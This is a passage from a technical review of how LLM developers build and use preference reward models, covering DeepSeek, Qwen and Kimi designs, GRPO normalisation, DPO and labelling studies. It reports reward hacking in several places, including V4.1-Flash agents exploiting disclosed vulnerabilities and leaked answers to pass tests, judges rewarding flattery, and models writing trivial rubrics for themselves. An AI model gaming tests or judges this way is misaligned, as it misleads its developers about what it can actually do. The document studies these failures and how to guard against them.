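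DeepSeek limited R1's preference rewards to 400 steps because it feared reward hacking. For V3.2, it merged reasoning, agent and "human alignment" training into one stage of reinforcement learning and ran thousands of steps. If general prompts were present throughout, V3.2 trained against the rubric scores for several times as long as R1 trained against its reward models. DeepSeek does not state what share of each batch was general prompts, so the amount of preference training could have been small. DeepSeek says it merged the stages to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses in a later stage what it learned in an earlier one. Continued training on mathematics and code may also have offset the kind of damage that showed up in R1's Codeforces chart.

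V3.2 used a slightly different version of GRPO as well. The advantage no longer includes a division by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

This removes a problem with rewards that come from a judge. Under the older formula, four answers with rewards of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 had the same advantages as four near-identical answers with rewards of 1.02, 1.01, 1.005 and 1.005. Now the first group has advantages of 1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, and the second has advantages of 0.01, 0, −0.005 and −0.005, so the trivial differences get a hundredth of the weight.

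The drawback is that the scale of each reward now matters. If one prompt has a rubric worth ten points and two answers score 8 and 4, their advantages are 2 and −2. A correct and an incorrect answer to a mathematics problem, scored 1 and 0, get 0.5 and −0.5, so the rubric would push the policy four times as hard. DeepSeek does not report how it scaled the rubric scores against the other rewards. It reports that the best strength for the KL penalty varies by domain and that mathematics can do well with a weak penalty or none. A stronger penalty on general prompts would be a natural guard against reward hacking, but the report does not give the strength used for those prompts.

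### The policy as its own judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further. Its starting point is that RLHF needs extensive human annotation to train a scalar reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. DeepSeek writes that it dispensed with such models altogether in V4. The replacement works roughly like this:

1. DeepSeek prepares training prompts with rubrics.
2. The policy answers a prompt.
3. The same network, now acting as a generative reward model, evaluates the answer under the rubric.
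4. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to improve the policy's answers, and also trains the network to judge better.

DeepSeek had used self-judging before V4, when V3 gave feedback on its own open-ended answers. In separate work by DeepSeek researchers, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative judge that scores answers pointwise. The new step in V4 is the last one, in which the policy learns to judge during its own training.

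Training a judge by reinforcement learning requires a way to tell good judgements from bad ones. A common method is to take examples with a known verdict and reward the judge for reaching it. DeepSeek does not describe its method. In its report, it mentions using "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" but does not say how many. These annotations probably supplied the verdicts, though they could also have been scores or rubrics. In the V4 model card, DeepSeek (2026) says only that its research team produces question-and-answer data "manually or automatically", with a small portion possibly based on user input.

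V4 may still have a more direct link to human opinion than R1, whose helpfulness labels all came from V3. In V4, a few human annotations shape the judge, which generalizes from them to everything else. This is far less human input than in the original RLHF.

Using one network as both policy and judge saves memory. R1's judge was a separate model as large as its policy, and the same arrangement for V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, would take a great deal of memory because V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. Sharing a network also keeps the judge up to date, because it changes along with the policy, whereas R1's reward model had learned from a fixed set of answers.

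DeepSeek says reasoning makes the judge's scoring "highly robust", but it offers no measurement of this. For R1, it published a chart of reward against an independent test.

An outside check would be useful because a network that has not learned that a claim is false can write the claim and then approve it. General leniency would do little harm, because GRPO uses only the differences between scores. A bias toward a particular style would be more serious. Answers in that style would score above the group's average and become more common, and a judge with the same bias would not penalize them. The human annotations are the only outside check on such preferences that DeepSeek mentions.

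Who picks the criteria also matters. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a model writes its own rubric before it answers, and part of the reward depends on whether the answer meets it. The paper notes that the model could cheat by writing a few trivial criteria that any answer would satisfy, so its method also scores the answer against a rubric from an outside dataset. DeepSeek says it "curated" the rubric-guided data for V4, which suggests that the policy did not invent its criteria on the spot, though a language model could still have written them in advance.

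R1's design included a separate safety model, but DeepSeek's descriptions of the general reward in V3.2 and V4 do not mention one. They also do not explain how a rubric weighs a useful answer against a dangerous one.

### Distillation instead of a mixed final stage

V4 also changed where preference rewards enter training. For V3.2, DeepSeek first trained specialist models for domains such as mathematics, programming and search, each with its own reinforcement learning. The process also covered writing and general questions. The specialists then wrote training examples, which a new model learned to imitate. The new model was only slightly weaker than the specialists, and the mixed stage of reinforcement learning closed the gap.

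In V4, DeepSeek kept the specialists but replaced the mixed stage entirely with *on-policy distillation*. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. "On-policy" means that the student practises on text it has written itself. The student answers a prompt, and a teacher suited to that kind of prompt processes the same text. At each position, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. With *N* teachers, the quantity to minimise is

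$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{E_i})$$

where π_θ is the student, π_{E_i} is the *i*-th teacher, *w*_i is that teacher's weight and D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure used in the KL penalty. V4 had more than ten teachers.

For example, someone writes that they have left a job they hated, and the student is equally likely to begin its reply with "Sorry" or "Congratulations". The teacher gives these words probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. If the student shifts to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

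The teacher gives the student much more information than a reward does, because it supplies a target at every token instead of one number for the whole answer. Earlier versions of the method used only the probability of the token the student had chosen. DeepSeek found that this made training noisy and often unstable, so it compared probabilities across the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

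This arrangement separates preference rewards differently from R1, because reward models and judges are now used only to train the specialists. The released model learns people's preferences by matching a teacher that trained on preference scores. If that teacher has learned to flatter its judge, the student will copy the flattery, but flattering more than the teacher would not lower its loss, which is lowest when the two match. Preference training also cannot degrade the programming specialist, which is a separate model. DeepSeek reported a decline in programming as the warning sign for R1, so the separation should allow longer training on preferences. DeepSeek does not say whether it trained for longer.

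DeepSeek's explanations for the two designs are hard to reconcile. In December 2025 it wrote that a single mixed stage balanced performance across domains effectively. Four months later it wrote that distillation avoids the loss of performance often seen in mixed reinforcement learning. Both can be true if mixing worked for V3.2 and became harder as DeepSeek added domains. The notes to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast by Nathan Lambert, similarly say that combining mathematics, code and agent tasks in one run eventually improves one ability at the expense of another. They add that specialists are easy to divide among teams, so some of the appeal of distillation is organisational and unrelated to how well anyone can model preferences.

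According to the same notes, the Chinese company Xiaomi introduced distillation from several teachers in MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026, and NVIDIA used two rounds of it with more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra in June. Lambert also lists OpenAI's latest GPT models as using this method. Microsoft instead trained MAI-Thinking-1 on the reasoning traces of three specialist models, followed by a final round of reinforcement learning. The Chinese model GLM-5 went through separate rounds for reasoning, then agent tasks, then general requests, so its general training came last, as R1's had.

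DeepSeek's next report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a model released that September. DeepSeek increased the number of teachers to more than 40 but says it did not change the training algorithms. In describing post-training, DeepSeek mostly covers agent tasks with automatic tests and does not explain how it rewarded open-ended writing or advice.

Human feedback enters this process without a preference reward model. Employees and outside partners used the model in their daily work and volunteered feedback, and DeepSeek turned the failures they reported into simulated tasks on which the model could practise. For example, if an employee complains that the model filled in a form wrongly, the complaint can become an exercise with a test that checks whether the form is filled in correctly.

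Despite the tests, DeepSeek frequently saw agents attempt reward hacking during V4.1-Flash's reinforcement learning. Some exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, and some obtained leaked answers from services that host copies of software packages. DeepSeek responded by further restricting what each agent's computing environment could do and which network connections it could make. These defences are sensible for agent tasks, but they do not stop a judge from favouring an essay for the wrong reasons.

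### Qwen's human preferences and Kimi's self-criticism

Alibaba's Qwen3, released in spring 2025, stayed closer to InstructGPT in its use of human preference labels. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage called General RL with three kinds of reward. Rules check things like format and whether the response follows explicit instructions. If a question has a reference answer, an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores the response by comparing it with that answer. For everything else, a scalar reward model trained on human preference data scores the response, with the aim of making answers more helpful and engaging.

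Qwen's middle category covers questions with reference answers. A question such as "Why did the Roman Republic fall?" has no single correct wording, so a model compares the answer with a reference answer, as V3's reward model did. DeepSeek singled out this kind of comparison as fairly resistant to hacking when the reference is short. Having this category leaves fewer prompts to the preference model, the reward most open to exploitation. Qwen credits well-designed rules with preventing reward hacking, but that claim does not cover the preference scores.

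Only Qwen3's larger models went through the full sequence of stages, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* compares to R1's. The smaller ones first imitated the outputs of larger models and then matched a teacher's token probabilities on their own text. Qwen thus used on-policy distillation a year before V4, with a large model teaching a small one. The small models learned preferences indirectly, through their teachers, as V4 later did.

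Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used self-judging before V4. Its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that answers without long reasoning. According to *Kimi K2*, a summary of that report, Moonshot first fine-tuned K2 as a critic on open-source and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, K2 wrote several responses to a general prompt, then acted as the critic and compared them in pairs against several rubrics, some of them from human annotators. K2 had some freedom in how it weighted the rubrics.

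K2's training updated the critic on problems with checkable answers to keep its judgments from drifting along with the policy. If K2 writes two solutions to an algebra problem and the critic ranks the wrong one higher, a checker can expose the mistake and training can correct the critic. The critic is thus regularly trained on evidence that does not depend on its own judgments. It is uncertain how far this improves its judgments of essays. Spotting a false step in algebra and noticing that a condolence letter is cold are different skills, and the summary reports no measurement of the transfer.

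The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends generative reward models from conversation to agents that write code, search, or produce documents and other artifacts. Moonshot applied these models on top of verified rewards, in addition to the usual use of preference rewards for tasks where no check exists. For example, if two programs pass every test but one is much easier to read, a preference score can separate them.

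Moonshot says the judgements follow its own internal values, which include helpfulness, relevance, an appropriate level of detail, attractive output and strict instruction-following. To guard against hacking, it used several alternative rubrics suited to different contexts, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit a flaw in any one of them. But if one judge applies all the rubrics, changing the rubric will not remove the judge's own biases. K2.5's training algorithm, like V3.2's, subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Moonshot has since released a larger model, K3, but the launch post (Kimi, 2026) left the details of training to a separate technical report.

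### The designs side by side

The table compares the rewards for general or open-ended requests, with R1 as the baseline.

| Model | Who or what made the labels | Form of the reward model | What it scores | Length of use | Guard against reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 for helpfulness; not stated for safety | Two scalar models | General prompts | Last 400 steps | Short duration |
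| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Not stated | Generative, with a rubric for each prompt | General tasks and some search tasks | Part of a mixed stage lasting thousands of steps | Not stated |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | A small set of human annotations; number and type not stated | Generative; the policy judges with rubrics | Tasks that are hard to verify | Not stated | Reinforcement learning of the judge |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Restricted environments, for agent tasks |
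| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Human preference data | Scalar | Requests without a reference answer | Not stated | Rules, for checkable requirements |
| *Kimi K2* | Open-source and in-house preference datasets; labellers not stated | Generative and pairwise; the policy judges with rubrics | General prompts | Not stated | Updating the critic on checkable problems |
| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Not stated | Generative, with rubrics | Chat and several kinds of agent task | Not stated | Several alternative rubrics |

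The column on length of use has the most gaps. Only R1's entry gives the duration of preference training itself. Without that figure for the later models, readers cannot tell whether the newer judges can be used for long training runs or whether developers still stop early.

The form of the reward model shows a clearer trend. The two scalar designs date from the first half of 2025, and every later entry that describes a form uses a generative model with rubrics. This is good evidence that such judges are workable in large training runs at two companies, but weaker evidence that they are better than scalar models. DeepSeek and Moonshot read and cite each other's reports, so their agreement does not come from independent experiments. Developers also tend to publish the methods they kept. DeepSeek was unusual in describing its failed attempts with process reward models for R1, but it has published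 no comparable account of the scalar model it dropped in V4.

The benchmark scores in these reports cannot isolate the effect of any one change, because each new model changes many things at once. Between V3.2 and V4-Pro, DeepSeek more than doubled the number of parameters, redesigned the attention mechanism, changed the judge and replaced the last stage of training. Any of these could explain an improvement in V4's writing. Comparing V3.2 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant trained only on reasoning data, does not isolate the contribution of general rewards either, because DeepSeek also relaxed the length penalty for Speciale and added data and a reward method for mathematical proofs.

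In the V4.1-Flash report, DeepSeek attributes essentially all the gains it observed to better data and training environments, on the grounds that it left the optimisation procedure unchanged. That does make a new algorithm an unlikely explanation. But the base model and its architecture also changed, and the report has no comparison that separates their effect from that of the post-training data.

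Facebook Research's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* examines a choice close to the one DeepSeek made in V4. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model as a judge, then used its written judgements to reward a policy. They got better results when the judge was trained on answers from the policy it would score.

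## What theory says about learning and optimising preference scores

Some of what developers found by trial and error follows from the mathematics of preference scores. The mathematics gives a reason for dropping the standard deviation from GRPO, as DeepSeek did, and helps explain why a judge does better when it learns from the policy's own answers. It also shows that there is a limit to what a reward model can learn from comparisons, however many labels a developer buys.

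### What comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose a reward model has learned from pairs in which both answers respond to the same prompt. Now add 5 to its scores for every answer to a question about tax, and subtract 3 from its scores for every wedding message. The differences within each prompt stay the same, so the Bradley-Terry probabilities do too. For any amount *c*(*x*) that depends only on the prompt,

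$$\sigma\big([r(x,A)+c(x)]-[r(x,B)+c(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)$$

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would determine its value. The constant *c*(*x*) is not identifiable. A trained network will still output some constant for each prompt, but the labels do not determine it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem is general, since several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that a reward model does not measure on an absolute scale. If a tax answer scores 4 and a wedding message scores 2, the tax answer may still be worse, and no single cut-off separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones across prompts.

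Developers could determine the constants by using different labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the formula doesn't require the two answers to share a prompt, so a labeller could compare a wedding message with an answer to a tax question. Absolute labels, such as R1's "safe" and "unsafe", also work.

Bradley-Terry fixes the scale of the scores by assuming a set amount of noise in people's choices, so a gap of 1 always means the higher-scored answer has a 73% chance of winning. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that also learn how noisy each answer's score is. In those models, doubling every score and every noise level changes no prediction, so the scale is also undetermined. The paper recovers it with labels for whether an answer clears each of two fixed thresholds.

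Even where the scale is identifiable, it measures how consistently a labeller chooses, not how much better one answer is. If a judge always picks the slightly better of two emails, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the emails' scores grows, and the gap stops growing only because of regularisation or the end of training. None of this depends on output length, so it also applies to reasoning models.

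### What GRPO removes, and what that costs

GRPO makes the missing constant harmless. Take one reward model with scores *r*ᵢ and another with scores λ*r*ᵢ + *c*, where λ is positive. For a group of answers to one prompt, the second model gives

$$\frac{(\lambda r_i+c)-(\lambda\,\text{mean}(r)+c)}{\lambda\,\text{std}(r)}=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Subtracting the mean removes *c*, and dividing by the standard deviation removes λ. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that in a group of two, the higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, however large the gap between their scores.

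Removing the scale of the scores lets near-ties move the policy as much as clear differences do, because the squared advantages in a group of *G* answers always add up to *G* unless all the scores are equal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out the extreme case, in which all the answers tie except one that scores slightly higher. With R1's groups of 16, that answer would get an advantage of 3.87 and the others −0.26, exactly as if it were the only correct solution among 16 attempts at a mathematics problem.

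With right-or-wrong rewards, the damage is limited. The standard deviation still gives some questions more weight than others. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias. But in a group of 16, the standard deviation can only range from about 0.24, when one answer is right or one is wrong, to 0.5, when half are right, so the weights differ by a factor of about two at most. Scores from a reward model can be arbitrarily close together, so the difference in weights has no such limit.

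Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe the consequence by splitting each score into true quality plus random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, it makes up 8% of the variance in scores on a prompt where the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1, but 90% on a prompt where that figure is 0.1. GRPO gives both prompts the same total weight. Without dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, the typical advantage on the second prompt would still be mostly noise, but it would do less harm because it would be about 0.3 instead of 1.

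Li and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 real user prompts, using a Bradley-Terry reward model. Dropping the division raised the model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its score on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. The change made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, as the argument implies. They trained one model per setting and capped outputs at 1,024 tokens, so the gain may differ in size for long reasoning traces.

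*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for agents. With the division, the error in each prompt's update is at least proportional to the noise divided by the variance of the rewards. The bound matters only if the noise persists when the variance shrinks. An exact checker has no noise, so the bound is zero.

Random noise tends to cancel over many prompts, but a consistent bias does not. If a reward model gives 0.02 extra to any answer with bullet points, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores turns that into a full-sized reward for bullet points on every prompt where the answers are otherwise equal. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this effect in image generation, calls it "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking to it.

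*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows the opposite failure, in which a single wildly wrong score can nearly erase the differences among the rest. Suppose four answers deserve scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, but the reward model mistakenly gives the last one 50. The gap in advantage between the first and third answers shrinks from 2.45 to 0.07, so the policy learns almost nothing about which of them is better.

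*Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, argues that the division keeps the training signal reliable when rewards are sparse, because it emphasises whatever differences exist between answers. That is a good reason to keep it for a hard mathematics problem that the policy rarely solves, but a poor one when all the answers are competent, as with five competent condolence letters.

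GRPO also divides each output's update by the number of tokens in the output, which matters more for reasoning models. A below-average output of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of an equally bad output of 1,000 tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a length bias and suggests it may explain part of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's traces. *DeepSeek-V3.2* dropped the standard deviation but kept the division by length.

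### Where the KL penalty leads

If training ran to completion, the KL penalty would determine where it ended. For a fixed reference policy π_ref, the policy that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its total over all possible outputs, *Z*(*x*), makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, write the quantity being maximised in terms of π\*:

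$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*.

For example, a policy might write a stiff condolence letter with probability 0.9 and a warm one with probability 0.1, where the stiff letter scores 0 and the warm one scores 1. The optimum raises the warm letter's probability to 45% when β is 0.5, and to more than 99.9% when β is 0.1. Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, because *Z*(*x*) cancels it. Doubling both scores has the same effect as halving β.

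Standard GRPO leads to a different policy. Vojnovic and Yun show that dividing by the standard deviation of the scores weakens the penalty as the scores become more alike, and that the gradient of GRPO's penalty is that of a different divergence. For example, if the reference policy writes two answers equally often, their scores differ by 0.01 and β is 0.04, the formula above gives the better answer a probability of 56%. GRPO with very large groups settles on at least 99.8%, however small the gap in scores. Training can therefore nearly eliminate an answer that the reward model scores about as highly as the other. The analysis ignores GRPO's limit on each update, but that limit mainly affects the speed of training.

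GRPO returns to the standard optimum if it subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, and reweights the penalty by the ratio of an output's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. DeepSeek made both changes in V3.2, ten months after Vojnovic and Yun's note. It justified the new penalty by its stability, since the old one could put unbounded weight on tokens that were much less likely under the current policy than under the reference policy. V3.2 also limits its updates and discards some low-scoring outputs, so it matches the theory only approximately.

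A reasoning model's output consists of a trace and an answer, and R1's helpfulness model scored only the answer. Under the formula, all traces that lead to the same answer therefore get the same factor exp(*r*/β), so their probabilities relative to one another stay as they were in the reference policy. At the optimum, such a score changes which answers the policy gives but not how it reasons towards any particular one. This did not apply to safety prompts, because R1's safety model also took the trace as input.

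R1 is unlikely to have come near such an optimum in 400 steps. DeepSeek's periodic replacement of the reference policy can also weaken the penalty. According to the formula, if training reached the optimum before each replacement, *k* rounds would have the same effect as dividing β by *k*.

### Doing without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula in reverse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the policy:

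$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*), because there are far too many possible outputs to add up. But it depends only on the prompt, and comparisons are blind to anything that depends only on the prompt. When Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, *Z*(*x*) cancelled:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(A)-g(B)]\big),\qquad g(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

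Here *A* is the preferred answer, *B* is the rejected one, and *g* measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. Because β times *g* replaces the reward model's score, the developer can train the policy directly on labelled pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any set of Bradley-Terry preferences can be represented by a policy in this way.

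DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it does not train on new answers from the policy. A reward model can score whatever the policy writes next, including answers to prompts that nobody has labelled. *DeepSeekMath* gives some indirect evidence that this matters. It compared two versions of a simpler method, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. The version that drew solutions from the current policy matched the version with a fixed set early in training and clearly beat it later, once the policy had moved away from its starting point. DeepSeek did not run that comparison for DPO, and the task was mathematics.

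Long traces also make DPO harder to apply, because it needs the probability of each answer, and for a reasoning model that means summing over every trace that could have led to it. The practical alternative is to treat the trace and answer as one long output, but then a label meant for the answer also trains the trace. With β at 0.1, the policy's implied preference reaches 73% once training has raised the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000. Making each of 1,000 tokens in the preferred output 1% more likely nearly achieves this. Small changes in the trace can therefore produce most of the reduction in the loss, even if they have little to do with why someone liked the answer. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO with models of up to 6 billion parameters on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, none of which involved long reasoning.

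### When people disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score, even if people want opposite things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that influences a label but is not given to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison, taken over all labellers and rival answers.

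Suppose people ask for feedback on short stories. Sixty per cent of labellers like blunt criticism best, then gentle criticism, then pure praise. The other 40% like gentle criticism best, then pure praise, then blunt criticism.

| Answer | Wins against blunt | Wins against gentle | Wins against praise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt criticism | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle criticism | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
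| Pure praise | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Gentle criticism gets the highest score, although a majority prefers blunt criticism to either alternative. The fitted scores are about 0.31 for gentle, 0 for blunt and −1.24 for praise, so the reward model predicts that gentle beats blunt 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Without praise among the candidates, blunt criticism would have scored highest. With a weak KL penalty, the policy will give nearly everyone the gentle version instead of finding out which version each person prefers.

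Borda count also does not reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If including the information benefits the poorer 20% of users by 10 points and bothers the others by 1 point, the average gain is 1.2 points. Four in five labellers still vote against it, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

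A better loss function can't fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because the comparisons don't contain the necessary information. They also find that the Borda ranking agrees with average benefit if hidden context affects every answer's value in the same random way. This may describe tired or careless labellers, but not people with opposed tastes.

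The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can assign any scores, and pairs chosen uniformly at random from a finite list of answers. The last assumption is the least realistic for essays or reasoning traces, since labellers only see answers that particular models tend to write. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry pattern, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the developer sampled. The praise example is a small case of this. In practice the reward model computes something like a Borda count weighted towards common answers.

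R1's helpfulness labels all came from one judge, DeepSeek-V3, so its reward model did not combine the preferences of a population. Any merging of human preferences happened earlier, when V3 learned its own. R1 used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which avoided another form of hidden context. When a developer pools the two kinds of label, the reward model has no information about which standard the labeller applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model output a range of scores for each answer, since a wide range can indicate that the labels conflict.

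### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that accuracy is not enough. Training also needs *reward variance*, which means that scores differ among the answers the current policy is likely to write. A reward model could rank every possible answer correctly and still give nearly equal scores to everything the policy actually produces, with large gaps only for answers the policy would almost never write. The policy would then get very little signal about how to change.

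Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the time the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount:

$$\text{time}\;\geq\; C\cdot\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit rises tenfold. Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow even when training with a very inaccurate one is fast, provided the inaccurate one gives a high score to some good answer within the policy's reach. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because answers that are common for one policy may be rare for another.

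The main theorem covers ordinary language models, but *C* depends on the maximum output length, so the limit may be of little use for traces of many thousands of tokens. The other two results assume a much simpler policy, with a separate adjustable number for every possible output. All three assume exact gradients, but real training estimates them from a few samples.

The theorems also concern rewards that are not rescaled for each prompt. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would enlarge small gaps back to full size, so a noiseless reward model with tiny gaps need not slow learning. With a noisy reward model, the division enlarges the noise too, so a developer whose model barely separates the policy's answers has to choose between slow learning without the division and noisy learning with it.

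Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a strong existing reward model to stand in for human judgement. When they compressed that reward model's scores into a narrower range without changing the ranking, its accuracy stayed at 100%, but it improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. In the first epochs, some of the less accurate models even worked better than the uncompressed original. With longer training, however, their true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, so accuracy still matters for how far training can safely go.

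The experiment compared reward models whose training pairs came from different sources. The reward model trained only on the policy's own answers had a reward variance of 0.63, against 0.31 for the one trained only on other models' answers. It was also more accurate on the policy's answers (66% against 59%), but less accurate on the other models' answers (63% against 76%). A benchmark built from other models' answers would therefore give a higher score to the reward model that is worse at judging the policy being trained.

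## Experiments on building reward models: labels, data and form

DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model to copy the choices of a single AI judge. How much that matters depends on how consistently people choose and how often an AI judge agrees with them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured both. They also tested which comparisons are worth keeping and whether a reward model should write out its reasoning before scoring.

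### How often people and AI judges agree

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They could look up facts online but could not use language models. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

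$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\text{average squared difference between two annotators' ratings}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The dataset's kappa is 0.89.

That number describes only the labels that remained after cleaning. For each comparison, the researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another, and dropped the comparison if those three were more than 2 points apart. Suppose five people give ratings of −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3. The last three are kept and average 2.33, so the label becomes 2, and the ratings from the two people who preferred the other answer are discarded. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors is probably a better guide to how often two people pick the same answer.

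The labelling company may also affect the ratings. Those from annotators managed by Scale AI cluster around −2 and 2, while those from Translated, which handled the languages other than English, cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger ratings, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar answers. Either way, a filter like DeepSeek's, which keeps only pairs with a clear gap, would keep a much larger share of Scale AI's pairs.

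The human half of the PPE benchmark, which consists of votes by Chatbot Arena users, is a useful test of how often AI judges agree with people. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek report that GPT-4o picked the voter's choice 67.1% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 65.3%, and DeepSeek-V2.5, the predecessor of the model that labelled R1's data, 62.8%. Guessing would give 50%. These models are all from 2024, and current ones may do better.

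No judge could score 100% on this test, because voters disagree. If any two voters agreed 73% of the time on every pair, a judge that always picked the majority's choice would match a given vote about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. This is only a rough ceiling, because the 73% comes from different people and prompts. Scores above 67% are clearly possible, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reached 79.8% on the same votes with a scalar reward model of 8 billion parameters.

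DeepSeek kept only the clear cases for R1, where agreement with people is presumably higher than 62.8%, so the share of wrong labels may be lower than the 37.2% this figure implies. Labels like these should be called "human preferences" only if someone has checked them against people's judgments on similar requests, and DeepSeek has published no such check for R1. A judge may differ from voters for good reason, since voters can fall for a confident mistake. Its labels then record something other than the voters' preferences, and "AI preference labels" is the accurate term.

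"Human label" needs some explanation as well. The annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 could consult search engines and language models, as long as they made the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues at Skywork tested how much this help was worth by adding newly checked pairs to the training data of a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
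|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and language models, under a strict protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each condition used a different batch of pairs, and differences between batches could shift the score by up to 0.6, so the gain of 0.4 may not be real. In a companion experiment, language models working without human examples raised the score by only 0.1. Unaided people were therefore hardly more useful than unaided AI judges, and most of the benefit came from careful checking.

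### Biases towards length, position and agreeable answers

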